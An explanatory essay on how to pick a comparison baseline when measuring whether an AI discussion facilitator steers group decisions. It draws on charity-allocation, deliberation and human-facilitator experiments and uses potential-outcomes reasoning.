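# Choosing a baseline for measuring how an AI facilitator influences group deliberation

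## What an AI facilitator does and why its influence needs a comparison

An AI facilitator is a language model that runs a group's discussion but does not take part in the decision. It usually works in a text chat, where it reads the members' messages and posts its own. The discussions considered here are deliberations, in which members exchange reasons before they decide or give their judgements.

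For example, five residents might use a chat run by an AI facilitator to divide £10,000 between a youth centre and a park, and settle on 45% for the youth centre. If one of them then complains that the AI changed the result, she could mean that the group would have given the youth centre less without a facilitator, or that they would have chosen a different share with the council officer who normally chairs these meetings. She could mean that the AI raised points missing from the council's leaflet, or that it always named the youth centre first and the reverse order would have produced a different split. Or she may only have noticed that most of them wanted about 35% before the chat began. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own comparison.

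### What the facilitator does

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss how to split a real charity budget in five-minute chats, and published the facilitators' instructions and some transcripts. One facilitator summarised the discussion. It was instructed to restate viewpoints when the group needed clarity, name tensions and propose next steps, but not to suggest numbers. Another checked for six problems, including a silent member, talk that drifted off topic, and agreement before anyone had given a reason. It had a matching kind of message for each problem, such as a question or an invitation to the quiet member. The problem it logged most often was hasty or unexplained agreement, 636 times.

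The facilitator that Córdova, Chiang and colleagues built for *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) also has to choose when to post. After each new message, a language model scores three possible moves from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to someone who has gone quiet, and a devil's advocate message that raises an alternative when the group seems to be settling on one option. If the highest score is above 70, the model writes that message and the system posts it. Otherwise the system posts nothing.

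Other systems draft a common statement for the group. The members send in their opinions separately, the system writes statements that might express their common ground, and the members criticise and rank those statements. With this kind of system, called a mediator, the members don't need to talk to each other.

The AI can do all this without holding a view about youth centres, but its summaries leave things out and its questions take the discussion in one direction rather than another. In one transcript from Parisi and colleagues, three people discuss two animal charities and one for orphans. One member had started from a 40/40/20 split and another from 50/50/0, and the facilitator restated both. When the first member offered to raise the animal charities to 50 each, the facilitator put 50/50/0 to the group as a proposal, and all three accepted. This may have steered them, but the facilitator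 had also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans, and all three had leaned towards animals from the start, so they might well have reached the same split unaided. In another chat, a facilitator opened with three ready-made splits, and one member picked the second. That looks more like influence, but to measure how much more, we would need to know what the group would have done otherwise, which a transcript doesn't record.

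### Effects relative to a baseline

Statisticians handle this "otherwise" with potential outcomes, which *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) traces back to work on randomised experiments in the 1920s. Every unit (here, a group) has one potential outcome for each treatment it could receive. The five residents, for example, have one outcome with the AI, another without it, and another with the council officer in the chair. A causal effect is a comparison between two of a group's potential outcomes. Only one of that group's outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single group. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

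Experimenters get around this problem by randomly assigning many groups to different conditions, called arms, and comparing the averages. Because assignment is random, the arms differ systematically only in their condition.

A baseline is the condition against which researchers compare the AI-facilitated groups. Write $Y$ for a group's decision, $Y(\text{AI})$ for its decision with the AI facilitator, $Y(b)$ for its decision under baseline $b$, and $E$ for the average over groups. The effect of the AI relative to that baseline is

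$$D_b = E[Y(\text{AI})] - E[Y(b)]$$

For the residents, $Y$ is the youth centre's share in per cent. When a group picks one option, $Y$ can be 1 or 0. For example, Córdova and colleagues count a group as right only if all three members chose the best job candidate. If $Y$ is 1 for a right group and 0 otherwise, $E[Y]$ is the proportion of groups that were right.

A facilitator steers a group when it moves the group's decision in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it. The AI steers relative to $b$ if $D_b$ differs from zero by more than chance would explain. This test does not determine whether the steering is objectionable.

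Now suppose that somebody else prefers a different baseline, $c$. Subtract one effect from the other:

$$D_b - D_c = \big(E[Y(\text{AI})] - E[Y(b)]\big) - \big(E[Y(\text{AI})] - E[Y(c)]\big) = E[Y(c)] - E[Y(b)]$$

The AI has dropped out. Two baselines disagree by exactly the difference between the baselines, whatever the AI does.

Suppose that groups like the residents' give the youth centre 45% on average with the AI, 40% when they talk alone, and 47% with a human facilitator. The AI's effect is +5 percentage points (the unit for a difference between two percentages) relative to groups without AI, and −2 relative to groups with a human facilitator. One researcher could report that the AI increases the youth centre's share and another that it reduces it, and both would have calculated correctly. The two effects differ by 7 points because the baselines do (47 − 40 = 7). With another AI that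 averaged 42%, the effects would be +2 and −5, still 7 points apart.

The signs conflict whenever the AI's average falls between the two baselines. Ranking two AI systems by the outcomes their groups reach doesn't require a baseline. In the example, the first AI produces a share 3 points higher than the second whichever baseline is used. Deciding which AI is more neutral does require one, because the second is closer to groups talking alone and the first is closer to human facilitators.

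The identity holds exactly only for averages over the same population of groups, with the same question and the same AI. When the effects come from separate experiments, they also reflect differences in participants and chance. The AI can also have a great deal of influence when its average effect is zero, if it raises the outcome in half the groups and lowers it by the same amount in the other half.

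Medicine has long faced the same problem of choosing a comparison. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a meta-analysis of group therapy, reports a standardised benefit of 0.89 compared with a waiting list or minimal attention. The benefit is 0.28 against usual treatment and −0.12 against active control conditions, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparisons draw on different trials, so the gaps don't come only from the baselines. Still, this order is expected, because a comparison condition that itself helps people shrinks the measured effect, as *Scalable interventions for refugees* points out.

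### Four baselines and four ideas of neutrality

The choice of baseline therefore determines which question a study answers. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* makes the same point about health and social programmes: when the control group receives an existing treatment, the question becomes whether the new treatment is better than the existing one. There are four main candidate baselines for AI facilitators, each based on a different idea of what a neutral facilitator would be. Two of them involve briefing materials or framings. Briefing materials are the written information and arguments that organisers give participants before they deliberate. A framing is one way of wording, ordering or emphasising the same question and options.

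| Baseline | Question it answers | Idea of neutrality behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation without AI | What changes because an AI takes part at all? | Non-interference: the decision stays where the group would have taken it alone |
| A human facilitator | What changes because an AI, and not a person, runs the discussion? | Impartial conduct: the AI treats members and options as a fair-minded person in the chair would |
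| Standard briefing materials | Where does the AI take a group, compared with information that organisers already use? | An accepted starting point: the AI does not pull the group away from material that the parties regard as fair |
| A random draw of framings | What changes because the AI chose this framing and not another acceptable one? | Symmetry between framings: no acceptable wording or order has a privileged place |

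Researchers often choose a baseline for practical reasons. Córdova and colleagues compared their AI with no facilitator because most group discussions have none, and a human one is often too expensive or too hard to arrange. This baseline makes sense if the aim is to help such groups, but it doesn't show how the AI compares with a good human facilitator. Researchers can also use more than one baseline, as Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) did in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*.

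Any baseline is a condition that researchers have to design, and the details of that design affect the result. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that talks privately with participants for seven minutes before they discuss a policy in groups of three. Participants in the comparison condition watched an unrelated seven-minute video instead. Without the video, a difference between the conditions could have come from the delay rather than the AI.

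### Why opinions before the discussion are not a baseline

The table omits the comparison most people would probably think of first, which is with what the members wanted before they started talking. This comparison requires only one questionnaire before the chat and one after. If the residents averaged 35% before the chat and 45% after it, the AI seems to have moved them by ten points.

The trouble is that people change their minds when they talk to each other, with or without an AI. Write $Y_0$ for the average of the members' opinions before the discussion. The change from before to after then splits into two parts:

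$$E[Y(\text{AI})] - E[Y_0] = D_{\text{no AI}} + \big(E[Y(\text{no AI})] - E[Y_0]\big)$$

The bracket at the end is the change due to discussion alone. In the invented numbers, groups without AI go from 35% to 40%, so half of the ten-point change has nothing to do with the AI. People's opinions before they deliberate can't substitute for the outcome of a deliberation, because they don't include the effect of discussion.

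In real data, nearly all of the change seen with a facilitator can also occur without one. Parisi and colleagues scored the agreement within each group from 0 to 100, before and after every discussion. The average rose from 50.4 to 82.2 with the summarising facilitator and from 51.1 to 77.5 with the facilitator that watched for problems. These are gains of 31.8 and 26.4 points, but the average also rose by 28.9 points, from 51.8 to 80.7, with no facilitator. Subtracting that rise leaves 2.9 points for the summarising facilitator and −2.5 for the other, and neither effect was statistically significant. Members also revised their individual allocations by similar amounts in all three conditions.

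A consistent shift in one direction doesn't prove that the AI influenced the group either. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants became more opposed to police use of live facial recognition, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but the direction of change did not depend on whether they had talked to the AI. Individual opinions changed by an average of 0.73 points among those who had talked to the AI and 0.79 among those who had watched the video. However, those who had talked to the AI changed their opinions more before the discussion and less during it. If the researchers had taken their first measurement after the private conversation, the AI would have appeared to make people more stubborn.

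Jury awards show how large an error a simple before-and-after comparison could cause. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports that in more than 500 mock juries, the jury's award was systematically higher than the median of what its members had favored beforehand. If an AI had facilitated these juries, a before-and-after comparison would have attributed the increase to the AI, even though it occurs without one.

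This flaw has been known since at least 1963, when the methodologists Campbell and Stanley labelled the design "pre-experimental" (Wuensch, 2022, *The Pretest-Posttest Design With No Control Group*). Another weakness is that the first questionnaire can set people thinking and so change their later answers, as the textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Research* describes. Comparing arms deals with much of this, provided that participants in every arm fill in the same questionnaire.

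Treating any departure from people's initial opinions as suspect, on the view that those opinions are what they really want, is an objection to deliberation itself. One can hold that view, but it implies that the five residents were steering each other. Initial opinions are still worth collecting, because they let researchers check that the arms started from similar places. Li and colleagues also used them to put supporters and opponents of a policy in the same group where they could.

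### How much a group agrees and what it agrees on

Many experiments with facilitators measure agreement, and their results are easily mistaken for evidence about steering. Suppose all five residents in one group end up at 45% for the youth centre, and all five in another end up at 20%. Agreement is perfect in both groups, yet the youth centre gets £4,500 from the first and £2,000 from the second. Agreement can also rise a good deal while the average stays the same, as when five people spread between 25% and 65%, with an average of 45%, all converge on 45%.

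Steering concerns what the group agrees on, so $Y$ has to be the decision itself, such as a budget share, the chosen option or a position on a scale. Measuring only how much the group agrees can miss steering. Parisi and colleagues found that an AI facilitator lowered one charity's share of a real budget by 5.5 percentage points, relative to groups without AI, but did not significantly change agreement.

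## Comparing with a group that has no AI

The 5.5-point drop is relative to groups that talked without a facilitator. "No AI" can also mean people who never talk to each other, or groups that follow the AI's routine without an AI running it. Either baseline could have given a different number.

### What "no AI" can mean

Suppose the council tries all of these on people like the five residents. Some people read the leaflet and vote by post without meeting. Some groups meet and talk with nobody in charge. Other groups work through a printed card with the questions the AI usually asks, such as whether everyone has given a reason. Groups with the AI give the youth centre 45%, as before. All the figures are invented.

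| Condition without AI | Youth centre's share | Effect of the AI relative to it | What the effect includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion: people vote separately | 35% | +10 points | Talking, the facilitator's routine, and whatever the AI itself adds |
| Discussion without a facilitator | 40% | +5 points | The routine and whatever the AI itself adds |
| The same procedure without AI: groups follow the card | 43% | +2 points | Only what the AI itself adds, such as its timing, its wording and its choice of what to repeat |

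For a council choosing between a postal vote and an AI-run meeting, the relevant effect is 10 points. If its residents already meet on their own, the relevant effect is 5 points. The council would lose 2 points by printing a card instead of using the AI. That 2-point difference is also the closest measure of what people suspect when they complain that the AI changed the result, because the groups with the card had the same questions as the groups with the AI.

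Li and colleagues tested their private AI conversation before the discussion with 1,173 participants in 391 groups. They compared participants who talked to the AI with some who watched a video and others who spent the seven minutes writing alone. Those who wrote considered the same questions as the AI's users: what their view was and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone with a different view might argue.

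The outcome was discussion quality, which a language model measured by scoring the messages on the Discourse Quality Index. The index covers such things as the reasons people give and their respect for counterarguments. Effect sizes are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Discussions were better after the AI conversation than after the video (d = 0.31) or after writing alone (d = 0.27). Writing alone barely differed from the video (d = 0.05).

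The AI outperformed the video by 0.23 points on the index. It outperformed writing alone by 0.19 points, and writing alone outperformed the video by 0.03 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). So most of the AI's benefit doesn't seem to come from having seven minutes and some good questions, which a comparison with only the video couldn't have shown. The 0.03 estimate is rough, though, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to +0.19 points.

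Writing alone also didn't exactly reproduce the AI's procedure. Among those who wrote alone, 41.7% admitted a gap in their knowledge of the policy, compared with 21.5% of those who talked to the AI. This is probably because the written instructions asked everyone about such gaps, whereas the AI chose when to ask. Fixed instructions can't exactly reproduce an AI that adapts to each person, so researchers can only choose which parts of its routine to keep. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* did this with an arm in which groups got a one-time message.

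A Finnish experiment kept much more of the procedure. In April 2026, 470 students at the University of Turku met on Zoom in 86 groups for about two hours, and each group wrote three recommendations on using AI in university studies. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe the two-by-two design in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* Each group had AI to help it learn about the topic, AI to help it integrate its members' viewpoints, both, or neither.

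Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* that every group also had a trained human facilitator. A comparison with the groups that had neither kind of AI will therefore show what the AI tools add to a discussion that a person is already running, but not what an AI facilitator does. Jäske and colleagues planned to compare knowledge, attitudes, trust and perceived quality. Attitudes matter most for detecting steering, because the students were discussing rules for AI and the groups that had AI might have come to favour looser ones. The university has the students' 258 recommendations, but Kulha and colleagues left the effects of the AI for later publications.

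### The charity experiment

The 5.5 points come from the larger of two studies by Parisi and colleagues, with 675 participants in 225 groups. Each group discussed nine charities in three discussions, with three different charities in each. One discussion had the summarising facilitator, one had the facilitator that watched for problems, and one had no facilitator, in random order. Members set their own allocations before and after each discussion. The two studies together paid out $7,200. A group's choices had more weight in the payout if its members agreed more, so people had a reason to converge.

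The groups mostly converged with or without a facilitator. At least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete agreement, which may explain why neither facilitator raised agreement significantly. Participants still preferred the facilitated discussions, often because these felt more inclusive. Yet members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and the average rating for feeling heard was 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 with none.

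What the groups agreed on did change. The Global Fund for Women's share fell by 5.5 percentage points in discussions with the facilitator that watched for problems, and by 3.8 points with the summarising one. Both differences had p-values below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce gaps this large less than once in a thousand tries. With three charities in each discussion, the average share is a third, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an average share. The loss was small in money. By a rough calculation that ignores the weighting for agreement, the two facilitators together cost the charity about $65 of the $6,281 that the study distributed.

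After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues proposed that the facilitator's summaries anchor the group, meaning that later judgements shift towards numbers the group has already seen. In their account, somebody suggests an unusual split, perhaps one that gives a charity nothing, and the facilitator repeats it in a summary next to the other proposals. The group then sees the numbers a second time, from an apparently neutral source.

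One unfacilitated chat shows how a group can drop such a proposal when nobody keeps repeating it. The members used the pseudonyms Bear, Lion and Cat. Bear wanted to split the money equally between two charities and give nothing to the Global Fund for Women, because its purpose seemed too vague. Lion checked that Bear really meant nothing for women and said that was an option. Cat wanted to give something to all three charities. Bear gave way, Lion suggested a 50/30/20 split with the 20 for women, and everyone accepted. A facilitator that listed Bear's split among the proposals might have kept the group considering it, though Lion had also repeated it and the group still chose a different split.

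Parisi and colleagues left out a human facilitator for much the same reason as Córdova and colleagues: hardly anyone pays for a professional in a five-minute meeting or a quick committee vote. They also wanted to avoid differences between human facilitators and to run more groups than they could have staffed. These are good reasons for very short meetings, but they don't apply to a council meeting that already has an officer in the chair.

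### How far to trust the steering result

The researchers designed the study to detect changes in agreement and describe the steering analysis as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were eighteen differences to test. At the usual 5% threshold, eighteen tests produce about one false positive on average even if the facilitators have no effect. The threshold here was 0.001, and the chance that at least one of eighteen tests falls below that by luck is under 2%, so the number of comparisons alone doesn't explain the result.

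The p-value depends on what the test counted as one observation. After a discussion, a group's three members usually give almost the same allocation, so their three answers hold little more information than one. If the test treated them as independent, its standard error was too small by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7. With the full factor, a reported p-value of 0.001 should have been about 0.06.

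The two drops also support each other less than they seem to, because both are measured against the same unfacilitated discussions. Each group discussed the Global Fund for Women once, so there were only about 75 discussions of it under each condition. If the groups that discussed it without a facilitator happened to be generous to the charity, both facilitators would appear to have lowered its share.

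That could happen because the analysis compared allocations after the discussion without subtracting members' initial allocations. Random assignment evens out starting points only on average. The charity's share also depends on the other two charities in the discussion, which varied at random. The researchers have every participant's initial allocation, so they could easily check this by adjusting for those allocations and for the competing charities.

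The order of the discussions is another problem. Each group went through all three conditions, so about two thirds of the unfacilitated discussions came after the group had already worked with an AI facilitator. Members could have picked up its techniques, such as stating a full split or asking the quiet person. In the first round, agreement rose by 25.1 points without a facilitator and by 29.6 with the summarising one. By the third round, the gains were 32.9 and 32.8. Unfacilitated groups may have improved by learning from the AI or just through practice, and with standard errors of three to four points, the pattern could be noise. Comparing only first rounds would avoid this problem, but it would leave about 25 discussions per condition for any one charity.

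So an AI facilitator may well have lowered this charity's share, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the evidence that anchoring caused it is weaker still. The larger drop came with the facilitator whose main job was not summarising, although it too could quote members' ideas back to them. Parisi and colleagues point out that the shifts were larger for charities on which unfacilitated groups varied more. Anchoring on outliers would produce this pattern, but so would chance, because averages of more variable numbers differ more by luck. Their counts of common phrases in the facilitators' messages, such as "split" and "proposed", show that facilitators repeated proposals, but not that this changed anybody's mind. A direct test would allow some facilitators to repeat members' numbers and forbid others to.

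Parisi and colleagues make a similar claim about the smaller study, in which 68 groups used facilitators based on three different language models. They report that Gemini raised the International Fund for Animal Welfare's share relative to groups without AI. But every discussion in that study had an AI facilitator, so the groups without AI must come from the other study, and people were not randomly assigned between the two. Members' average agreement before they talked was 44.2 in the Gemini discussions and 51.8 in the unfacilitated ones, so the groups may have differed from the start. The comparison is a reason to test whether Gemini has this effect, but it isn't enough to attribute the difference to Gemini.

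A follow-up with two of the same researchers shows how easily separate samples differ. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own facilitation rules based on earlier conversations, and tested the rules on new groups. Before the discussions began, the new participants were less favourable to AI facilitation than the earlier ones (3.93 against 4.10 out of 5). Liu and colleagues therefore warn that their comparison between the two studies is not a randomised estimate of cause and effect.

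Their model's rules happen to favour questions over templates with numbers that could anchor a group. If anchoring lowered the Global Fund for Women's share, a facilitator with these rules should lower it less. Their experiment can't show whether it does, because every conversation in it had an AI facilitator.

### Whether an unaided group is neutral

Comparing groups with and without the AI tests whether it changed the outcome. Treating any difference as a departure from neutrality also assumes that a group without the AI is unsteered. Members can influence a decision as much as a facilitator can, even if "steering" strictly refers only to what a facilitator does, and an unaided group has nobody whose job is to notice that influence.

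Some of this pressure comes from dominant speakers. In the chat about the Global Fund for Women, Lion raised the question, checked what Bear meant and proposed the winning split. Lion did much of a facilitator's work while having a preference about the outcome. Unaided groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. This may be why only about a third of the unfacilitated groups in Córdova and colleagues' hiring task chose the best candidate.

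A dominant speaker can decide the outcome of one group without biasing the baseline. If talkative people are as likely to prefer the park as the youth centre, they push some groups towards the park and others towards the youth centre, and the average over many groups does not change. The average shifts only if talkative people tend to share a view, for instance because parents of teenagers talk most.

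Group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after talking to each other, doesn't cancel out so easily. If most residents start mildly in favour of the youth centre, polarization raises the centre's share in group after group, and so raises the average.

Li and colleagues found polarization in the 88 groups that had no members on opposite sides. They measured how far each person's opinion was from neutral on a scale from 0 to 3. During the discussion, this distance grew by 0.36 points among participants who had watched the video and so had no AI at any stage. It grew by 0.24 points among those who had talked to the AI beforehand, but the difference was not significant. In groups with members on both sides, opinions hardly became more extreme. The no-AI baseline for polarization therefore depends on whether a researcher recruits like-minded or mixed groups.

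A defender of this baseline can accept all of that and still say the baseline measures what changes when a group adopts the AI. Suppose a like-minded group of residents, deliberating without the AI, would raise the youth centre's share to 55%, and the AI asks about the park often enough to hold that share at 45%. Adopting the AI reduces the youth centre's share by 10 points, or £1,000. That is true whether the 55% was the group's considered judgement or the result of five people pushing each other further. The assumption about unaided groups is needed only for the further claim that the AI took the group away from its own decision.

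The reply seems right, but it works only if the comparison groups do what the real ones would have done. An unfacilitated chat meets that condition for residents who normally meet by themselves. If they normally meet with a council officer, though, using that chat as the baseline compares the AI with a situation that never occurs.

### When participants bring their own AI

A discussion without an AI facilitator can still involve AI. In November 2025, Parisi and colleagues asked participants how strongly they agreed that they had used AI assistants for interpersonal tasks such as writing messages or resolving conflicts. The average was 3.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A year later, Córdova and colleagues noted that people increasingly bring AI assistants into meetings and that organisations are adding shared assistants to their workspaces.

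One transcript from the charity experiment may show this. Less than a minute after the facilitator's opening message, a member called Gorilla posted a polished argument for a 40/30/30 split. It was nearly a hundred words long, described the charities' work as "holistic" and praised their transparency. Gorilla's next message was "Guy how about this". The average participant in discussions with that facilitator wrote about 41 words in the entire chat. Gorilla might have prepared the text earlier, but it reads like an AI assistant's output. The group adopted the split Gorilla had posted. This group had an AI facilitator, but a member of an unfacilitated group could have pasted in the same paragraph.

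How people's own use of AI affects the baseline depends on when they use it. If some formed their opinions with AI's help weeks earlier, random assignment spreads them evenly across the arms. The comparison remains valid, but it measures the effect of adding an AI facilitator to a group of people who already use AI. That effect could be smaller than a few years ago if the facilitator mostly raises points members have already seen in their own chats.

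Private use during the discussion is a bigger problem, because it puts AI into the arm that is supposed to have none. Suppose the facilitator raises the youth centre's share by $D$ points, and that in a proportion $q$ of the "no AI" groups somebody consults an assistant that has the same effect. If nobody in the facilitated groups does so, the measured effect is

$$D - qD = (1 - q)D$$

With $D = 5$ and $q = 0.3$, the researchers would measure 3.5 points instead of 5. But private assistants may not push the same way as the facilitator. If they lowered the share by 5 points in those groups, the researchers would measure 6.5 points, which would overstate the facilitator's influence.

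Researchers can at least ask participants whether they used an AI outside the study. Li and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they had looked for information elsewhere, with a search engine or another AI. More of those who had talked to the study's AI said yes. That AI had instructions to suggest a search when someone asked it for a fact, so some of the extra searching was an effect of the AI rather than contamination. The question covered search engines and AI together, so the answers can't show how many people in the comparison groups had used a chatbot. A separate question about AI would be better, although some people wouldn't admit to using it.

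Researchers can control AI use more strictly by having groups meet in a room without phones or use a chat that blocks pasted text. These groups' decisions show what people do without any AI during the discussion, which is the right comparison for a jury that has to hand in its phones. The five residents would have their phones with them, so the better baseline for them is a group with no AI facilitator whose members may use AI as they normally would, with a record of how often they do.

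## Comparing with a human facilitator

If a council officer normally runs the residents' meetings, an officer should also run the meetings in the comparison arm. In the invented numbers, the AI's effect relative to this baseline was −2 percentage points (45% with the AI, 47% with an officer).

By this standard, a facilitator is neutral if they act impartially and are accountable for their conduct. The officer may well change the split just by being there, but the residents can complain to the council, which can ask the officer for an explanation or send someone else next time. Whether that makes officers a good standard for an AI depends on how much human facilitators influence decisions. Three experiments with human facilitators, none involving AI, give some idea of that influence.

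### What a facilitator should and shouldn't do

On paper, a human facilitator has a modest job. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, describe someone who gets the discussion going, makes sure everyone has a chance to speak and stops the loudest members from dominating. Facilitators need the power to interrupt people, but they aren't supposed to use it to favor one side, and they should keep their own views about the options to themselves. Professional facilitators in Deliberative Polls, where citizens discuss an issue in small groups, are also told not to force a consensus.

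Many facilitators do more than this, such as reframing what people say, adding information or openly supporting an option. In 2009, one of the two researchers attended the weekly meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil. The facilitators there shouted, interrupted people and manipulated the agenda. They also warned that anyone who criticised the city government would get no city money for their projects.

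Those meetings are clearly a poor standard of neutrality, but the cases where a facilitator does the job well are harder to judge. Suppose the officer follows the rules and invites the quiet residents to speak, and most of them prefer the park. The invitation will probably change the result by getting the park more money.

### Professionals, volunteers and group members

"A human facilitator" can mean several kinds of person, and the AI's effect relative to each could be different.

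A professional is the obvious choice if the council would otherwise hire one. But professionals with the same training may share the same habits. Spada and Vreeland suggest that many prefer consensus, because they have trained in conflict resolution and want participants to have a pleasant time. They think this might explain why group polarization doesn't appear in Deliberative Polls, though it does in laboratory discussions without a facilitator. If they are right, an AI that had no effect on polarization would seem to increase it when compared with a professional. Participants may also defer to a professional. Spada and Vreeland cite a laboratory experiment by Park (2012) in which facilitators had more influence when participants thought them more expert.

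A volunteer with an hour's training and a page of instructions is closer than a professional to what most community meetings could get. Volunteers probably differ from each other more than professionals do, so researchers would need more of them to estimate an average.

The cheapest option is to pick one of the five residents at random to run the meeting. Strictly speaking, she isn't a facilitator, because she is a party to the decision. Her influence also won't cancel out over many groups just because she is chosen at random. If 70% of residents prefer the youth centre, about 70% of groups will have a chair who prefers it, which gives the majority a further advantage. She may also hold back from arguing, which leaves four people to discuss the decision.

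An AI could easily look good next to an amateur facilitator and poor next to a professional, so readers need to know which kind a study used, not just that the facilitator was human.

### Three experiments on human facilitators

In São Tomé and Príncipe, the United Nations Development Programme organised a national deliberation in which citizens discussed the country's economic priorities in small meetings. The organisers randomly selected the discussion leaders from a group of civil society leaders and public officials. Some ran more than one meeting, so Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) could compare meetings with the same leader, and they found that these reached similar conclusions. According to Spada and Vreeland's account of the study, differences between leaders explained over a third of the variation in outcomes.

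Groups also tended to move towards their leader's own preferences. This finding is weaker, because the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, when the discussion could have changed the leaders' minds. Spada and Vreeland think this is unlikely, since the leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced. The "over a third" figure doesn't depend on the leaders' stated preferences.

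Spada and Vreeland wanted to control the direction of the influence, so they ran an experiment in a politics course at Yale, where 107 students voted on their own coursework and exams. The votes were binding, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment. They discussed each decision for 15 minutes in groups of four to six, with a graduate student as facilitator. Some facilitators read neutral statements. Others read three short statements in favour of one option and nodded or shook their heads while the students talked.

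The statements were reasonable arguments. A facilitator who favoured three short papers told the students that a short paper might take less time than a long one. A facilitator who favoured one short and one long paper pointed out that coming up with ideas is the hardest part, and that this option needed ideas for only one paper.

With a neutral facilitator, 17% of students voted for the long paper. Support was about 20 points higher when the facilitator argued for it. In the exam discussion, 6% voted for a single cumulative final exam with a neutral facilitator, and arguing for that exam reduced support for the alternative by about 20 points. Arguing for the popular option had smaller effects, but very few students were left to persuade.

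An earlier version of the study, *Participatory Decision Making* (Spada and Vreeland, 2010), combines both discussions and counts how many students changed their minds. With a neutral facilitator, 15 of 90 did. When the facilitator argued for something other than a student's initial preference, 25 of 66 did. When the facilitator argued for what the student already preferred, none of 58 did.

The size of these effects is less certain than it looks because, as in the charity experiment, votes within a group aren't independent. Spada and Vreeland didn't adjust for this, arguing that they had formed the groups at random, but the students in a group still shared a script and a discussion. If votes within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the standard errors should be about 1.3 times as large, and the t-statistic for the long paper would fall from 2.5 to about 1.9. The effect is probably still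 real, because it is large and consistent.

The same experiment suggests that even an impartial procedure can change a group's decision. In some groups, chosen at random, every student had to speak before anyone could speak twice. In the first discussion, this rule raised the vote for the less popular option by 17 points, nearly as much as a facilitator who argued for that option. The rule had no clear effect in the second discussion, perhaps because almost nobody there held the minority view.

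The third experiment compared facilitators from different institutions. Bosancianu, Garcia-Hernandez and Humphreys (2020), in *Three Facets of Political Inequality*, studied 188 meetings in Kampala, Uganda, about a charter that would commit the city authority to standards of service. They randomly chose which meetings one of the authority's own officials would chair. The others had a facilitator from an outside organisation who was trained to guide the discussion without bringing in personal or political opinions. There were 15 officials and 10 outside facilitators.

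With 25 facilitators and 188 meetings, the facilitators would appear to explain about 13% of the variation in outcomes by chance alone. The middle column below corrects for this.

| Question for the meeting | Variation explained by who facilitated | Meetings led by officials, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| How detailed budget reports should be | 9% | No clear difference |
| How the authority should communicate with residents | 35% | More often chose social media over meetings in person (p = 0.056) |
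| Whether spending should favour growth or equality | 14% | No clear difference |
| Whether to raise fees and provide more services | 13% | More often chose to raise fees than to lower them (p = 0.039) |
| Who should monitor the charter | None | No clear difference |
| Whether the authority is going in the right direction | 12% | Said yes more often, by 16 points (p = 0.088) |

The odds of a meeting choosing higher fees over lower ones were about four times as high when an official chaired it as when an outsider did. Officials tended to favour higher fees themselves, while only a minority of residents did in a survey before the meetings. This fits with officials influencing the decision, but the evidence isn't strong. Bosancianu and colleagues report eight comparisons between officials and outsiders, and only this one has a p-value below 0.05.

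The last row shows that for eight of the 15 officials, every meeting they led agreed that the authority was going in the right direction. Only one outside facilitator had the same record, and that person led a single meeting. The officials may not have pushed anyone, because residents may have told them what they thought an official wanted to hear. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that accountability makes a facilitator neutral, since the officials were accountable to the organisation that the residents were judging.

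### Why the estimates differ

Differences between facilitators explained over a third of the variation in São Tomé and an average of about 14% across the five charter questions in Kampala. At Yale, Spada and Vreeland found no differences between their 12 facilitators, although the scripts moved votes by 20 points.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the share of variation measures only how facilitators differ from each other. It would be zero if every facilitator pushed every group 20 points towards the long paper. At Yale, the scripts removed most of the differences between facilitators, and the influence came from the scripts' content. The leaders in São Tomé and Kampala had no script, so their own habits and opinions could influence their groups.

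The share of variation that facilitators explain also depends on how much groups differ for other reasons. The same facilitators would explain a smaller share in a city where neighbourhoods disagree sharply than in one where they mostly agree. This alone could produce quite different figures for São Tomé and Kampala.

In Kampala, the facilitators themselves reported what each meeting had decided. If one of them tended to write down "agreed" when a group was divided, that habit would count as influence. The choice between an official and an outsider was random, but some officials may have led meetings mainly in their own part of the city. Differences between neighbourhoods would then look like differences between facilitators.

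However, Spada and Vreeland mention an experiment by Farrar and colleagues (2009) that found no robust difference in policy views between groups with active and passive facilitators. Those facilitators kept their opinions to themselves. A facilitator who does the same may therefore have little effect on a group's final views, but the speaking rule at Yale is a reason not to assume this.

### Facilitator spread as a yardstick

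Facilitator spread is how much group outcomes vary because of who facilitates, and it gives a scale for judging the AI's influence. The residents already accept whichever officer the council sends, though a different officer might have produced a different split. If the AI changes the result less than switching officers would, it seems odd to object only to the AI.

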